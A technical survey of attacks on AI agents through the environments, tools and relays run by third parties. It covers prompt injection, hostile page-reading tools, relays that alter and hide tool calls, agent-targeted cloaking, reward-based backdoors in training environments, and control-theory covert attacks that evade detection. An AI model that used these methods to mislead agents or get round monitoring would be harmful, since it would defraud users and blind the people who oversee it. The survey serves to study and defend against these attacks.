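# Security risks of third-party environments for AI agents: what an attacker gains by controlling the agent loop and the environment

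## How an agent loop works and which parts of it outsiders run

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, or another learned policy, repeatedly picks an action and reads the result. People use agents to browse the web, write code, sort email and buy things. The agent's environment is everything it reads from and acts on, and much of that belongs to somebody else, such as a shop's website or a weather service's servers. A third-party environment is one that neither the agent's user nor its developer runs. The security risk is that its operator may be hostile, and could then choose both what the agent reads and what its actions do.

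"Agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), distinguishes what an agent does from how it is built, and describes its construction as a model coupled to a harness. The model proposes what to do next. The harness is the software that runs the loop. It builds the model's input, executes the model's tool calls and determines when to stop. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, identifies Claude as the model and Claude Code as the harness.

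*What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) proposes four conditions for calling something a harness: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools that let the model observe and change something outside itself; active management of what enters the model's input; and at least one check or limit that works whether or not the model complies. In an older use of the word, an evaluation harness runs a system on standard tasks and grades the result afterwards, whereas an agent harness acts during the task.

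### One pass through the loop

OpenAI's coding agent Codex is a useful example because *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what the program sends and receives at each step.

First the harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive. For Codex this includes standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a note on which folders it may write to and when it must ask permission, the current directory, and finally the user's request. Each message has a role that marks how much weight its content should carry, from system (highest) through developer and user to assistant (lowest).

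The harness sends the context to the model, and the model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and the model first requests a command that prints the file. Guo and colleagues emphasize that the model only proposes an action at this stage, and that the harness must validate the call and then either runs or rejects it.

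If the harness accepts the call, it executes it. Some calls, such as editing a file, sending an email or placing an order, change the environment's state, while others, such as printing a file, do not. Either way, the call returns an observation, such as the file's text, a status message or an error. The harness appends the observation to the context, alongside the call that produced it, and runs the model again on the longer context. The run ends when the model returns a message that contains no tool call. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same stopping rule in its formal model of an agent.

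Codex sends the whole conversation with every request so that the model service does not have to store anything between requests. The model's only record of its earlier actions is therefore the one in the latest request. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, Codex replaces this record with a shorter version when it grows past a set length. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness that checks after every tool result whether the conversation has grown too long.

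Vendors define "turn" differently. OpenAI uses it for everything from the user's request to the final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic uses it for a single pass through the loop, so when Claude fixes failing tests, running the test suite is turn 1 and reading the relevant files is turn 2. "Step" is a less ambiguous word for a single pass.

### Notation

Most papers on agents borrow their notation from the partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choice in which the chooser cannot see the full situation. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, are the usual reference. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, apply it to language-model agents. With the user's task written out separately as u,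 and steps counted from 1, it looks like this:

- sₜ is the hidden state: everything that is true of the environment at step t.
- oₜ is the observation that the agent holds when it is about to act at step t.
- aₜ is the action it then takes.
- hₜ = (u, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ) is the history up to that moment.
- π is the policy, which maps the history to the next action: aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ).
- T is the transition rule, which maps the state and the action to the next state: sₜ₊₁ ~ T(· | sₜ, aₜ).
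- Ω is the observation rule, which maps the new state to what the agent receives: oₜ₊₁ ~ Ω(· | sₜ₊₁).

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". A model can answer the same prompt in different ways, and an environment can also be random. If the environment is not random, T is an ordinary function, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. Some papers write the rules differently. For example, *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses one function that takes the old state and the action and returns the new state and the observation.

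Security depends on who supplies each part of the loop. The developer supplies π, which consists of a model and a harness, while T and Ω come from the environment. In *WebArena* (2023), a set of realistic websites that researchers built for testing agents, the transition rule is each site's code. On a real shop's website, T for the action "click Buy" is whatever the shop's servers do in response, and Ω is whatever page they send back.

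### Why the observation is normally all the agent has

Even on a modest website, the agent can't see most of the state. *WebOperator* (2025) divides this state into persistent parts, such as data on the server and cookies in the browser, and temporary parts, such as open tabs and the elements on the current page. The agent gets a snapshot, which in *TimeWarp* (2026), a test of web agents, may be the page's HTML code, an accessibility tree (a structured text outline of the page) or a screenshot.

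*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) gives three reasons why language-model agents never observe the state directly: the environment exposes only part of it, the model's context is limited, and access rules may keep the agent out. In a workplace example from Li and colleagues that covers all three, an agent updates a customer record in a company's systems. The state is the entire digital workspace, with perhaps millions of files, service settings and logs, but the agent observes only the updated record, a success message or an error. The workspace is too large for any context, and the agent would lack permission to read much of it.

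An agent may work from less history than the formula for hₜ includes. Web pages are long, so the *TimeWarp* agents work from the latest observation and their own previous responses, without the earlier pages.

An agent can look further by opening another page or querying another database, and each answer is one more observation. Li and colleagues prove that letting each answer determine the next query greatly reduces the number of reads needed when facts sit at the end of a chain, as when a customer record names an account, the account names a policy and the policy names an exception. Following a chain of D lookups takes at most D + 1 reads, while choosing all the reads in advance, with K candidates at every link, takes a number that grows as Kᴰ. For three links and ten candidates, that is four reads against several hundred. Engineers therefore can't simply remove an agent's dependence on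 what it has just read, because that dependence is most of what makes the loop useful. It also makes each next action depend on content that the agent did not author, as Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) note in *AgentDrift*.

### The parts that outsiders run

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an agent's observations and actions both pass largely through third-party services. This is the judgement of people in the industry, not a measurement.

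Websites are the most familiar environments that outsiders run. For example, a spare-parts supplier with an online shop keeps the stock list, prices and orders on its own servers. An agent that shops there relies on the supplier to report all of these accurately.

Hosted tool servers offer functions that a model can call by name, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Bolin's sample configuration includes a weather server. The server adds text to the context twice, first when it describes the tool and again when it returns the result of a call. It can also change its list of tools during a conversation. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but not MCP tools, which have to enforce their own limits.

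A relay sits between the harness and the model, so it is part of the loop, not the environment. Codex lets its user set the address to which it sends model requests, and any service that implements the same interface can receive them. For example, a small firm might buy model access from a reseller whose server forwards requests to the model's maker and returns the replies. Every Codex request contains the full conversation, so all of it passes through the reseller's server.

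Simulators and training environments stand in for the real world while developers build an agent. *WebAgent-R1* (2025) used one of these, *WebArena*, for reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. *AutoWebWorld* (2026) generates artificial websites from explicit lists of states and permitted moves, so a program can verify every outcome. Outsiders wrote *WebArena*'s transition rule, but developers can host the environment and run the rule on their own machines. When a vendor hosts a simulator, outsiders both write and run the rule.

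Developers can use test ranges run by contractors to try out agents before release. A developer might pay a security firm to build a mock company network on the firm's own machines, and then have an agent look for weak points in it. The firm decides which computers are on the network and what they can reach, and the developer may know the layout only from the firm's description.

Outsiders also supply harnesses. The Frontier Model Forum treats harness providers as a separate group from model developers and the companies that deploy agents.

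### A purchase, step by step

In a simple example, a user asks an agent with a payment card to buy a replacement pump with a given part number for under $200 from a particular supplier's website. The supplier is honest and nobody interferes. The agent's first observation, o₁, is an empty browser window.

| Step t | Action aₜ | What changes in the state | What the agent learns from oₜ₊₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
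| 1 | Searches the site for the part number | The server logs a visit | Two listings match, at $164 and $219 |
| 2 | Opens the $164 listing | The server logs another visit | The pump is in stock and fits the user's machine |
| 3 | Adds one pump to the cart | The cart record now holds one pump | The subtotal is $164 |
| 4 | Enters the delivery address | The site adds a delivery charge to the cart | The total is $176 |
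| 5 | Submits the card details and confirms | The site creates an order, and the card issuer approves a charge of $176 | The order has a number and a total of $176 |
| 6 | Opens the order's status page | Nothing that affects the order | The supplier is processing the order |

The model then writes a message to the user, with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

The agent applies the price limit twice. After step 1 it drops the $219 listing, and after step 4 it compares $176 with $200 before it pays. Both comparisons are sound, and both use figures from the supplier's own pages. The agent never sees what is in the third column of the table, such as the warehouse shelf or the card issuer's ledger. It sees only a page that reports an order. If the supplier is honest, the page matches the facts and relying on it does no harm.

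Researchers who test agents on purchases of this kind can check the result in ways the agent cannot, because they run the site. To score an order-placing task, *WebArena* checks whether the site has recorded an order, and *WebAgent-R1* describes scripts that extract the final state of a page and verify it. A customer's agent in a real shop lacks the access to the site that these checks require.

### Prompt injection

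The best-known attack on agents is prompt injection, in which the model wrongly treats text as an instruction. The attacker only has to put that text where the model will read it, and doesn't need to control the environment. Prompt injection comes in two forms.

In direct prompt injection, the user types text meant to override instructions from the agent's developer or operator. For example, a customer might tell a shop's support agent to ignore its refund rules.

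In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read as it works, such as a web page, a document or a tool's output. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender that contains hidden instructions for the user's email agent to gather sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker.

The definition depends heavily on the word "wrongly". Siu and colleagues object to an earlier formulation that counted any prompt inside a data input as an attack, since a user may legitimately want an agent to follow instructions in a file. The same request to delete a file can be housekeeping or sabotage, depending on who wrote it and what the user asked for. By their definition, an indirect injection occurs when the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The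 same distinction limits the defence proposed by He and colleagues. If a user tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, an attacker who can edit the file only has to add an item, and the defence does not cover such cases.

Work on indirect injection usually assumes the attacker controls little. In Pinjari and Saint-Germain's threat model, the attacker controls the content of some observation, but not the user's instruction, the model's weights or the tools' code. In the notation above, the attacker has tampered with an oₜ, but T still does what an honest operator wrote it to do.

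## What the attacker controls, and how this differs from attacking the prompt

The owner of a website, or of a relay between the harness and the model, can change much more than someone who plants an instruction on one of the site's pages. A useful way to rank attackers is by how much of the agent loop they control: the user's prompt, one field of content, the whole observation channel, the observation and action channels together, or the loop itself. The observation channel is the path by which results reach the agent, and the action channel is the path from the agent's chosen action to its effect.

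The pump purchase illustrates the ranking. In the honest run, the agent passed over a $219 listing and bought the $164 pump for $176 with delivery, within the user's $200 limit.

### Five positions, from the prompt to the loop

Control of the user's prompt is the weakest position, in the sense that it gives the attacker the least control over the agent loop. Suppose the user copies a ready-made request from a forum, and the attacker who posted it has added a line that names a preferred seller. The attacker has changed the task before the run begins, but can't see what happens or try again. Every page the agent reads is accurate, and every action does what it should. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that filters on input and output can cover a model that takes one input and returns one output, but not an agent that keeps memory,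 plans over many steps and uses tools. Ranking positions by authority would give a different order, because a model normally gives a user's message more weight than a product review.

An attacker with field-level control can write one piece of content in an environment that is otherwise genuine. A rival seller might post a review under the $164 listing that contains an instruction to buy the $219 pump, or that simply claims the cheaper one doesn't fit the user's machine. Many websites let strangers write such content. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tests agents on copies of six sites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn, chosen because users can edit much of what appears there.

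However, the rival can change only the review. The specification table still lists the user's machine as compatible, and the server still gives the true prices. *PIPES* (2026) likewise limits the attacker to replacing the value at one location in a tool's response, while the rest of the response, the earlier steps, the tool definitions and the agent's instructions stay fixed.

An attacker who controls the whole observation channel can replace Ω, the rule that determines what the agent sees, while leaving T, the rule that determines what its actions do, unchanged. This could happen if the agent reads websites through a hosted tool that converts pages to text, and the tool's operator works for the seller of the $219 pump. The tool reports that pump's price as $159, so the agent picks it as the cheaper of the two. The cart comes to $231 with delivery, but the tool reports $171. The agent correctly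 finds that both false figures are under its $200 limit, and pays. The honest shop charges $231, and the tool alters the receipt to show $171.

*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this attacker a "Man-in-the-Tool". The attacker alters what tools return, but has no access to the agent's internal state, system prompt or weights. Besides false facts, the paper considers false structure, in which fabricated links lead the agent in circles until it runs out of steps. In a shop, these might be compatibility pages that link only to one another, which could trap the agent even if it believed nothing false about the pump.

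An attacker who controls the environment decides both what the agent observes and what its actions do, over many steps. A hostile supplier has this control on its own website. For example, when the agent orders one new pump for $176, the server can record an order for a used one at the same price and still show a receipt for a new one. An attacker who controls only what the agent observes has to lead it into a harmful choice, but the supplier can cause harm even if the agent chooses correctly at every step.

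Tools offer the same opportunity. The attacker in *MalTool* (2026) is a developer who uploads a tool to a public platform and may add harmful code to a working tool, which still works as described. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a malicious tool that behaves plausibly while an agent tries it out and causes harm only when the final call contains a particular combination of settings. In one example, a search tool turns harmful when the call exports its results with cross-checking and citations switched off.

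The strongest position is loop control, in which the attacker runs the harness or sits between it and the model. At step 4 of the purchase, the model returns a tool call with the user's delivery address. A hostile relay replaces that address with the attacker's before passing the call on. The harness executes the altered call, and the honest shop ships to the attacker's address.

The relay can also hide the change from the model. The next request includes the altered call, but the relay restores the original address before the model reads it. The model can't notice the change because it has no other record to compare. Its final message to the user also passes through the relay. The false address remains in the harness's log and on the shop's server, where somebody could find it.

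A relay can't change how the shop behaves, but this makes little difference to the model's run, because the relay controls every observation the model receives and every action the model sends. An attacker who runs the whole harness also writes the system prompt, chooses the tools and decides when the run stops.

### What control adds to a single prompt attack

A single planted instruction has to get past the developer's filters and work the first time, and the next legitimate page the agent reads may contradict it. An attacker with more control avoids some of these difficulties.

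| What the attacker gains | In the pump purchase | Defence it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Many attempts | The shop tries a different wording on each page and each visit | A model or filter that resists most attempts but not all |
| Feedback from the agent's actions | The server logs which listings the agent opens and drops | Filters built around known attacks |
| Lies that agree across steps | Listing, cart and receipt show the same false price | Comparison of one observation with another |
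| False facts with no instruction | A page lists a used pump as new | Detectors that search data for commands |
| False confirmation | The status page describes an order that differs from the real one | Checks of the result after acting |
| Different content for different visitors | People see the true price and agents see a false one | Human spot checks and security scanners |

Many attempts help an attacker partly because each one is another chance to succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 2% chance per attempt becomes about 64% over 50 attempts. Assuming independence tends to overstate the attacker's chances, because when one version of a trick fails, close variants often fail too.

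An attacker who gets feedback can get around that by replacing versions that fail with better ones. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates this process. It plants a text, classifies the agent's response as success, partial success, detection or indifference, and has a language model rewrite the text using all earlier results. In *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker first observes the agent on honest tasks to learn which writable fields it reads, and favours those it reads earliest.

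Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the agent's visible actions. Someone who posts a review on another company's website probably can't, although they could test the attack on their own copy of the agent. The website's owner has the server logs, so they don't need to test it this way.

Consistency matters because an agent that doubts a price can open the cart and compare. This exposes a false price if the attacker controls only one field, but an attacker who controls every page can make the figures agree. In the study by Yan and colleagues, the agent makes three trial calls to a tool: one records a normal response, another checks that identifiers and checksums match, and the last tests for consistency in a sandbox. All three responses come from the tool being tested. Their detector relies partly on mismatches between responses, which a more careful attacker would try to avoid.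 Whether an attacker can avoid leaving any trace is partly a mathematical question, and there are proofs about it.

False facts are also hard for detectors to catch. The line "new, in stock, $176" contains no command, and an honest shop would write the same thing. Similarly, Yan and colleagues note that individual messages from their malicious tools need not look suspicious. The attacker can also supply the evidence the agent later uses to check its work. *VIGIL* (2026) models an attacker who inserts false requirements into tool definitions while the agent is planning and fabricates feedback while it is acting. In the pump purchase, the agent finishes by opening the order's status page, which adds nothing if the party that falsified the receipt also writes that page.

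Websites have long served different content to different visitors, a practice called cloaking. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes how a server can recognise an agent from its browser's attributes, traces of automation software, its network address and its behaviour. The server then sends the agent a page that looks identical to the human version but has different underlying content. The paper adds that a rule requiring agents to identify themselves would create a similar opening. A malicious tool can instead vary its behaviour over time, passing a trial and causing harm afterwards.

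### The conditions an attacker needs

How much an attacker gains from a strong position depends largely on delegated authority, which is the agent's power to do things that matter in the user's name. If the agent could only recommend a pump, the false price would lead to a bad recommendation, but a person would still decide whether to buy. A card that declines charges above $200 would have stopped the $231 payment, but not the purchase of the used pump at $176. Some attacks need very little authority. For example, the circular links that Zhan and colleagues describe waste an agent's steps whether or not it can spend money.

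Deception lasts longest when the agent has no independent channel, meaning a source of information that the attacker doesn't control. A message from the card issuer about a $231 charge would expose the altered receipt, but only after payment. The manufacturer's price list might expose the false price earlier if the agent read it by another route, since the hostile page-reading tool could falsify any page the agent reads through it.

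Zhan and colleagues assume in their model that agents have no independent channel, so agents can't consult alternative sources or check the truth directly. This assumption fits an agent with a single search tool, but it fits less well when the agent has its own browser and access to the user's bank account.

A relay can change messages unnoticed only if they also lack integrity checks. If the model's provider signed each reply and the harness verified the signature, the relay could not swap the delivery address unnoticed, though it could still read everything and withhold replies. Protecting what the model reads would also require the harness to sign its requests and the provider to verify them. Signatures don't protect against a hostile supplier, because its false receipt really does come from the supplier.

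Repeated interaction gives the attacker more attempts, feedback and time to build trust. An interaction with only one observation and one action offers none of these. But repetition also helps the defender. Yan and colleagues found that one or two trial calls gave their detector almost no information about a tool, and that its decisions became informative only with a third call.

Finally, the attacker needs some knowledge of the task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) treats this knowledge separately from access to the model. In its single-task condition, the attacker knows the exact request and the state of the environment, including file names and recipients' addresses. Chen and colleagues instead assume that the attacker doesn't know the user's instruction. An attacker who knows nothing about the pump purchase would have to write a vague review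 and hope it applied.

The supplier can learn the task from the agent. The agent's search reveals the part number, and its reactions to prices can reveal the limit. Suppose agents with the same instructions visit repeatedly, proceed whenever the total is within the limit and leave whenever it is higher. If the supplier knows the limit is between $164 and $219, it can halve the remaining range with each quote and find the limit to within a dollar in six quotes. It can then charge just under $200 for a pump it used to sell for $176 delivered. A relay doesn't need to guess, because it can read the user's instructions.

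### Three victims

In these examples, the victim is the user whose agent visits the hostile environment. The user loses money or data or gets a wrong answer, usually while the agent is running, so spending limits and outside records help.

When a developer trains an agent in someone else's environment, that environment can supply the rewards as well as the observations. For example, the vendor of a simulated shop could reward the agent slightly more for choosing one brand of pump. No real money is spent during training, but the released agent prefers that brand, and its users bear the cost. The vendor might also try to train in a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears.

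*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, treats this gap between cause and effect as a general feature of the field. It separates insertion, when the attacker introduces malicious content, from activation, when the content takes effect, because the two can occur at different times and in different components. Chu classifies attacks by timescale for a similar reason. An attack may act within a single model call, within a session or across sessions, or it may lie in the model's weights until a trigger appears. A clean training run is therefore weak evidence of safety. Tests in environments from other sources would be more informative.

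When an attacker is the customer and runs the model in their own harness, the victim is the model provider. Suppose a thief with stolen card details writes a system prompt that describes a real shop as a test site and the card as a dummy. The tool results support this story, but the orders are real. The model might refuse if it had accurate information, but everything it is told about the situation comes from the thief. The cardholder loses money, and the provider has supplied a service it meant to withhold. The provider has an independent source of information in its own account records, such as who pays for the account and what its other sessions look like.

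Most published threat models do not cover this case because they assume an honest user. Chen and colleagues, Mou and colleagues, and Alpay and Alpay (*AgentSecBench*, 2026) all state this assumption.

### How published threat models compare

| Threat model | What the attacker controls | Nearest position |
|---|---|---|
| Pinjari and Saint-Germain | The content of some observation | One field |
| *PIPES* | One component of a tool response, revised over repeated trials | One field, with feedback |
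| Mou and colleagues | Text that outsiders can write into the environment's state | One field |
| Chen and colleagues | One data source, revised after the attacker sees the agent's actions | One field, with feedback |
| Alpay and Alpay | Retrieved content and tool outputs | Part or all of the observation channel |
| *VIGIL* | Tool definitions and the feedback from tools | The observation channel |
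| Zhan and colleagues | What the tools return | The observation channel |
| Yan and colleagues | The behaviour of a tool, including a hidden harmful mode | Both channels, for that tool |
| *MalTool* | The code of a tool that the user installs | Both channels, for that tool |

None of these threat models lets the attacker control the agent loop. Mou and colleagues rule out attacker changes to the user's request, the system instructions, the tools' code and the model. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude compromised infrastructure, and Alpay and Alpay do not assume that the attacker has access to the running process.

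The definitions are sometimes broader than the experiments. Alpay and Alpay describe an "adversarial observation channel", and their attacker can influence both documents and tool outputs. They test three cases: a document containing an instruction that conflicts with a request to summarise it, retrieved text that includes another customer's secret, and a tool output that names an action the user's policy forbids. They do not test whether the agent acts on a false fact.

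The attacker that Zhan and colleagues define can transform the environment, but in their experiments they insert one, three or five false passages among ten, or add invented papers to a real citation network, so much of what the agent reads is still genuine. They judge, without having measured it, that such attacks are most feasible where agents discover third-party tools through the tools' descriptions or where outsiders can contribute to a knowledge base, and least feasible where the agent works in a sandbox with a fixed set of interfaces.

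An attacker with more control can always imitate one with less. For example, the owner of a website can tamper with one field and leave the rest unchanged. An agent that fails against text planted in a field is therefore also vulnerable to a hostile website that displays the same text. But an agent that resists the planted text may still be vulnerable to the website, because its owner can do things that a test of one field doesn't cover.

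Franklin and colleagues organise the subject differently. They define an agent trap as content in a web page or other digital resource that someone has designed to misdirect or exploit an agent, and they sort traps by what they target:

- Perception: instructions that the agent reads but people don't see, for example in a page's code or in the data of an image.
- Reasoning: slanted or authoritative wording that biases the agent's conclusions without giving it a command.
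- Memory and learning: false statements in a knowledge base or in stored memories, or corrupted examples and rewards.
- Action: explicit commands, for example to collect private data and send it to the attacker.
- Groups of agents: signals that make many similar agents act at once, or harmless-looking fragments that become an attack when several agents combine them.
- The human overseer: output from a compromised agent that exploits the overseer's own biases, such as the tendency to trust a machine.

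This classification helps a developer decide which component to protect, but it doesn't measure the attacker's power. The rival seller's review could target perception, reasoning or action, depending on its wording, and a hostile supplier could target all three. The definition also covers only content, such as a false receipt. It excludes a server that ships a used pump in response to a correct order, because the harm comes from what the server does rather than from anything the agent reads.

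The six classes also differ in how much evidence supports them. Franklin and colleagues describe the traps for groups of agents and for human overseers as more theoretical than the others. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps" that can easily hijack autonomous AI* quotes Franklin saying that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type has a documented proof of concept. Both statements can be true if one laboratory demonstration counts as a proof of concept, but the paper's wording better reflects how well researchers understand each class.

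### Is it only prompt injection under another name?

There is a good argument that attacking an agent through its environment is a form of prompt injection. Whatever the attacker controls, the model receives text, and it has no firm boundary between information and instructions. Alpay and Alpay describe the underlying fault as a confusion of data flow with authority, which applies to a hostile website as much as to a planted review. Truong-Le and colleagues offer a sensible rule that instructions in web pages, emails, documents and tool outputs may count as one mechanism when they exploit the same weakness. By that rule, planting instructions on fifty pages of a website is still prompt injection.

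Making agents immune to instructions from unauthorised sources would defeat many of the attacks that researchers have demonstrated. The attackers in *ToolHazard* and *IterInject* depend on planted instructions, and even the fabricated feedback in *VIGIL* imitates commands from the system. In the review by Truong-Le and colleagues, more papers cover the class made up of prompt injection and action hijacking than any other.

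Even if a developer achieved that, and the agent ignored every instruction in every page, the hostile page-reading tool would still report a total of $171 and the agent would still pay $231. The price on the page is not an instruction, and the agent has to use it because the user asked it to buy at the listed price.

Alpay and Alpay's formal definition of security shows why this case falls outside prompt injection. Let O be an observation that the attacker chooses and O₀ an honest one. Let Bad be the event that the agent's output breaks the application's policy, and let L(O) be the information in O that the policy allows the agent to use. The agent is secure, up to a small number ε, if

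|Pr(Bad | O) − Pr(Bad | O₀)| ≤ ε whenever L(O) = L(O₀).

Under the definition, the attacker may change the chance of a violation only through information that the agent is entitled to use, such as a price. The false page that shows $171 can have the same text as an honest page from a shop where the total really is $171. The agent then behaves the same way on both, so the definition holds with ε = 0. But the user loses money only with the false page, because of a fact about the shop that appears in neither text.

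Attacks on the action channel differ even more from prompt injection. When a server ships a used pump or a relay replaces an address, the model may have read nothing false at the time and chosen the right action. Truong-Le and colleagues make the same distinction, counting two attacks through the same artifact as distinct if one depends on the model following instructions and the other on executable code or malicious behaviour at run time. Attacks on tools and actions are the largest group among the 284 in their review, although this count reflects what researchers have described rather than what criminals do.

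What remains is largely ordinary fraud, since a dishonest shop can deceive a human customer with the same false receipt. The difference is that a human can check the receipt against a bank statement and, eventually, the parcel, while an agent may have only the shop's pages. The agent may also place many more orders before anybody opens the first parcel.

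## What theory proves about an attacker who controls observations and actions

A dishonest supplier can make the listing, the cart and the receipt agree with one another, but the fraud may still leave a trace. Control engineers worked on this problem before language-model agents existed, because the controllers of canals, factories and power grids know the machinery only through messages that someone else may be able to alter. For some systems, an attacker who controls the messages both to and from the controller can hide completely.

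### A takeover that the controller can't see

*A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems* (Smith, 2011) considers a controller that sends commands over a network to a physical process, called the plant, and receives measurements back. The attacker can read and add to both streams, and can predict how the plant responds to commands. In a covert attack, the attacker adds a signal to the commands, simulates its effect on the plant, and subtracts the simulated effect from the measurements.

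A water tank is enough to show why this works. Let xₖ be the true water level at step k, uₖ the amount of water the controller orders, and αₖ the amount the attacker adds to the order. (The letters follow control engineering here, so they don't match the notation for agents.) The level changes by the rule

xₖ₊₁ = a xₖ + b(uₖ + αₖ).

The attacker runs a simulation that contains only their own contribution,

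sₖ₊₁ = a sₖ + b αₖ, with s₀ = 0,

and reports xₖ − sₖ to the controller instead of xₖ. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

xₖ₊₁ − sₖ₊₁ = a(xₖ − sₖ) + b uₖ.

The reported level does not depend on the attacker's signal αₖ. It starts at the true level and then changes as the true level would if nobody interfered. The controller therefore receives the same readings as in a run without an attack and sends the same commands.

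Suppose a = 0.9 and b = 1. The tank then loses a tenth of its water at each step, and the controller holds the level at 50 cm by adding 5 cm each time. The attacker adds 1 cm more.

| Step | True level (cm) | Attacker's simulation (cm) | Reported level (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 51 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 51.9 | 1.9 | 50 |
| 10 | 56.5 | 6.5 | 50 |
| 50 | 59.9 | 9.9 | 50 |

The true level drifts towards 60 cm, where the extra loss of 1 cm per step balances the extra water. If the tank's walls are 55 cm high, the tank overflows at step 7 while the reading is 50 cm.

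The attacker doesn't need to know how the controller works, because the derivation holds for any controller. Smith also concludes that neither a perfect description of the noise nor a probing signal can reveal the attacker. If rain adds 2 cm, it enters xₖ but not sₖ, so the reported level rises by 2 cm as it should. If a suspicious operator orders 3 cm of extra water to see whether the gauge responds, the gauge responds correctly.

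He also simulated the attack on two irrigation canals fed from a reservoir through sluice gates. The attacker lowered the water level in the first canal from 0.64 to 0.54 metres and kept it 0.1 metres below target when the controller later raised the target to 0.94. The largest difference between the readings the controller received and those it would have received without an attack was 0.03 metres, in the second canal, for about ten minutes after the attack began. Smith judged that noise and small changes in flow would mask this difference, although the simulation contained no sensor noise. He wrote in a later version, *Covert misappropriation of networked control systems* (2015), that the work was meant to show how far a sophisticated attacker can hide a takeover.

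### What different attacks require

*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) classifies attacks along three dimensions. System knowledge is what the attacker knows in advance about the plant, the controller and its alarms. Disclosure is the ability to read the traffic, and disruption is the ability to change or block it or to interfere with the plant directly.

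| Attack | What the attacker does | System knowledge | Disclosure | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | Reads messages | None | Yes | No |
| Denial of service | Blocks messages | None | No | Yes |
| Replay | Records honest readings and sends them again | None | Yes | Yes |
| Bias injection | Adds a false offset too small to raise an alarm | Limited | No | Yes |
| Zero dynamics | Sends commands whose effects never show in the readings | Exact model of the plant | No | Yes |
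| Covert | Alters commands and removes the effect from the readings | A model of the plant, or more | Yes | Yes |

A replay attack is a simpler alternative to a covert one. The attacker records normal traffic, then plays it back while damaging the plant. Teixeira and colleagues identify this pattern in an experiment on a water management system and in one mode of Stuxnet, the malware that reportedly infected an industrial control system. The attacker doesn't need to understand the plant to falsify the readings, but may need to understand it to choose what damage to do.

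A replay is weak because a recording doesn't respond to anything. If the tank's operator starts adding 6 cm per step instead of 5, an untampered gauge climbs towards 60 cm, as would the covert attacker's gauge, while the recording stays at 50. A hostile page-reading tool has the same problem if it shows an agent yesterday's order page when today's order is for two pumps.

The sources disagree about how much a covert attacker must know. Teixeira and colleagues require full knowledge of the plant, the controller and the alarm system. Smith's derivation requires knowledge of only the plant, which is correct for his construction because the controller never enters the algebra. Later work lowers the requirement further. *A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Taheri, Khorasani and Meskin, 2025) cites a study that found it is enough to know how the measurements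 respond over time to a pulse of input and to control some of the channels.

Teixeira and colleagues use "stealthy" in a weaker sense than Smith does. They assume an alarm that predicts each measurement from the commands and earlier measurements, and sounds when the prediction error passes a threshold. An attack is stealthy if it keeps the error below the threshold, so it may still leave traces that a better alarm would find.

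### Control of the observations alone

An attacker who can't directly change an agent's actions has to make the agent choose badly. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies how much harm such an attacker can do, without becoming detectable, by replacing the observations of an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

Let P be the probability distribution over the victim's histories, meaning everything it observes and does, when nobody interferes. Let Q be the distribution under the attack. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are:

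KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₕ P(h) ln(P(h)/Q(h)),

where the sum runs over all histories h. An ε-illusory attack is one that makes the victim's expected return (its total reward) as low as possible while keeping KL(P ‖ Q) at or below ε. A perfect illusory attack changes what the victim sees and still has a divergence of zero.

Zero divergence means that the distributions P and Q are identical. Any detector raises an alarm on certain histories, and those histories are equally likely with and without an attack. A detector that raises false alarms in 3% of honest runs therefore catches 3% of attacks. Franzmeyer and colleagues' inequality implies only that the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to one, although they describe this as an error rate of one half for each. For example, a detector that never raises an alarm has no false alarms and misses every attack.

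When the divergence is small but not zero, the same inequality limits the detector. If p is the rate of false alarms and q the share of attacks it catches, then

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL(P ‖ Q).

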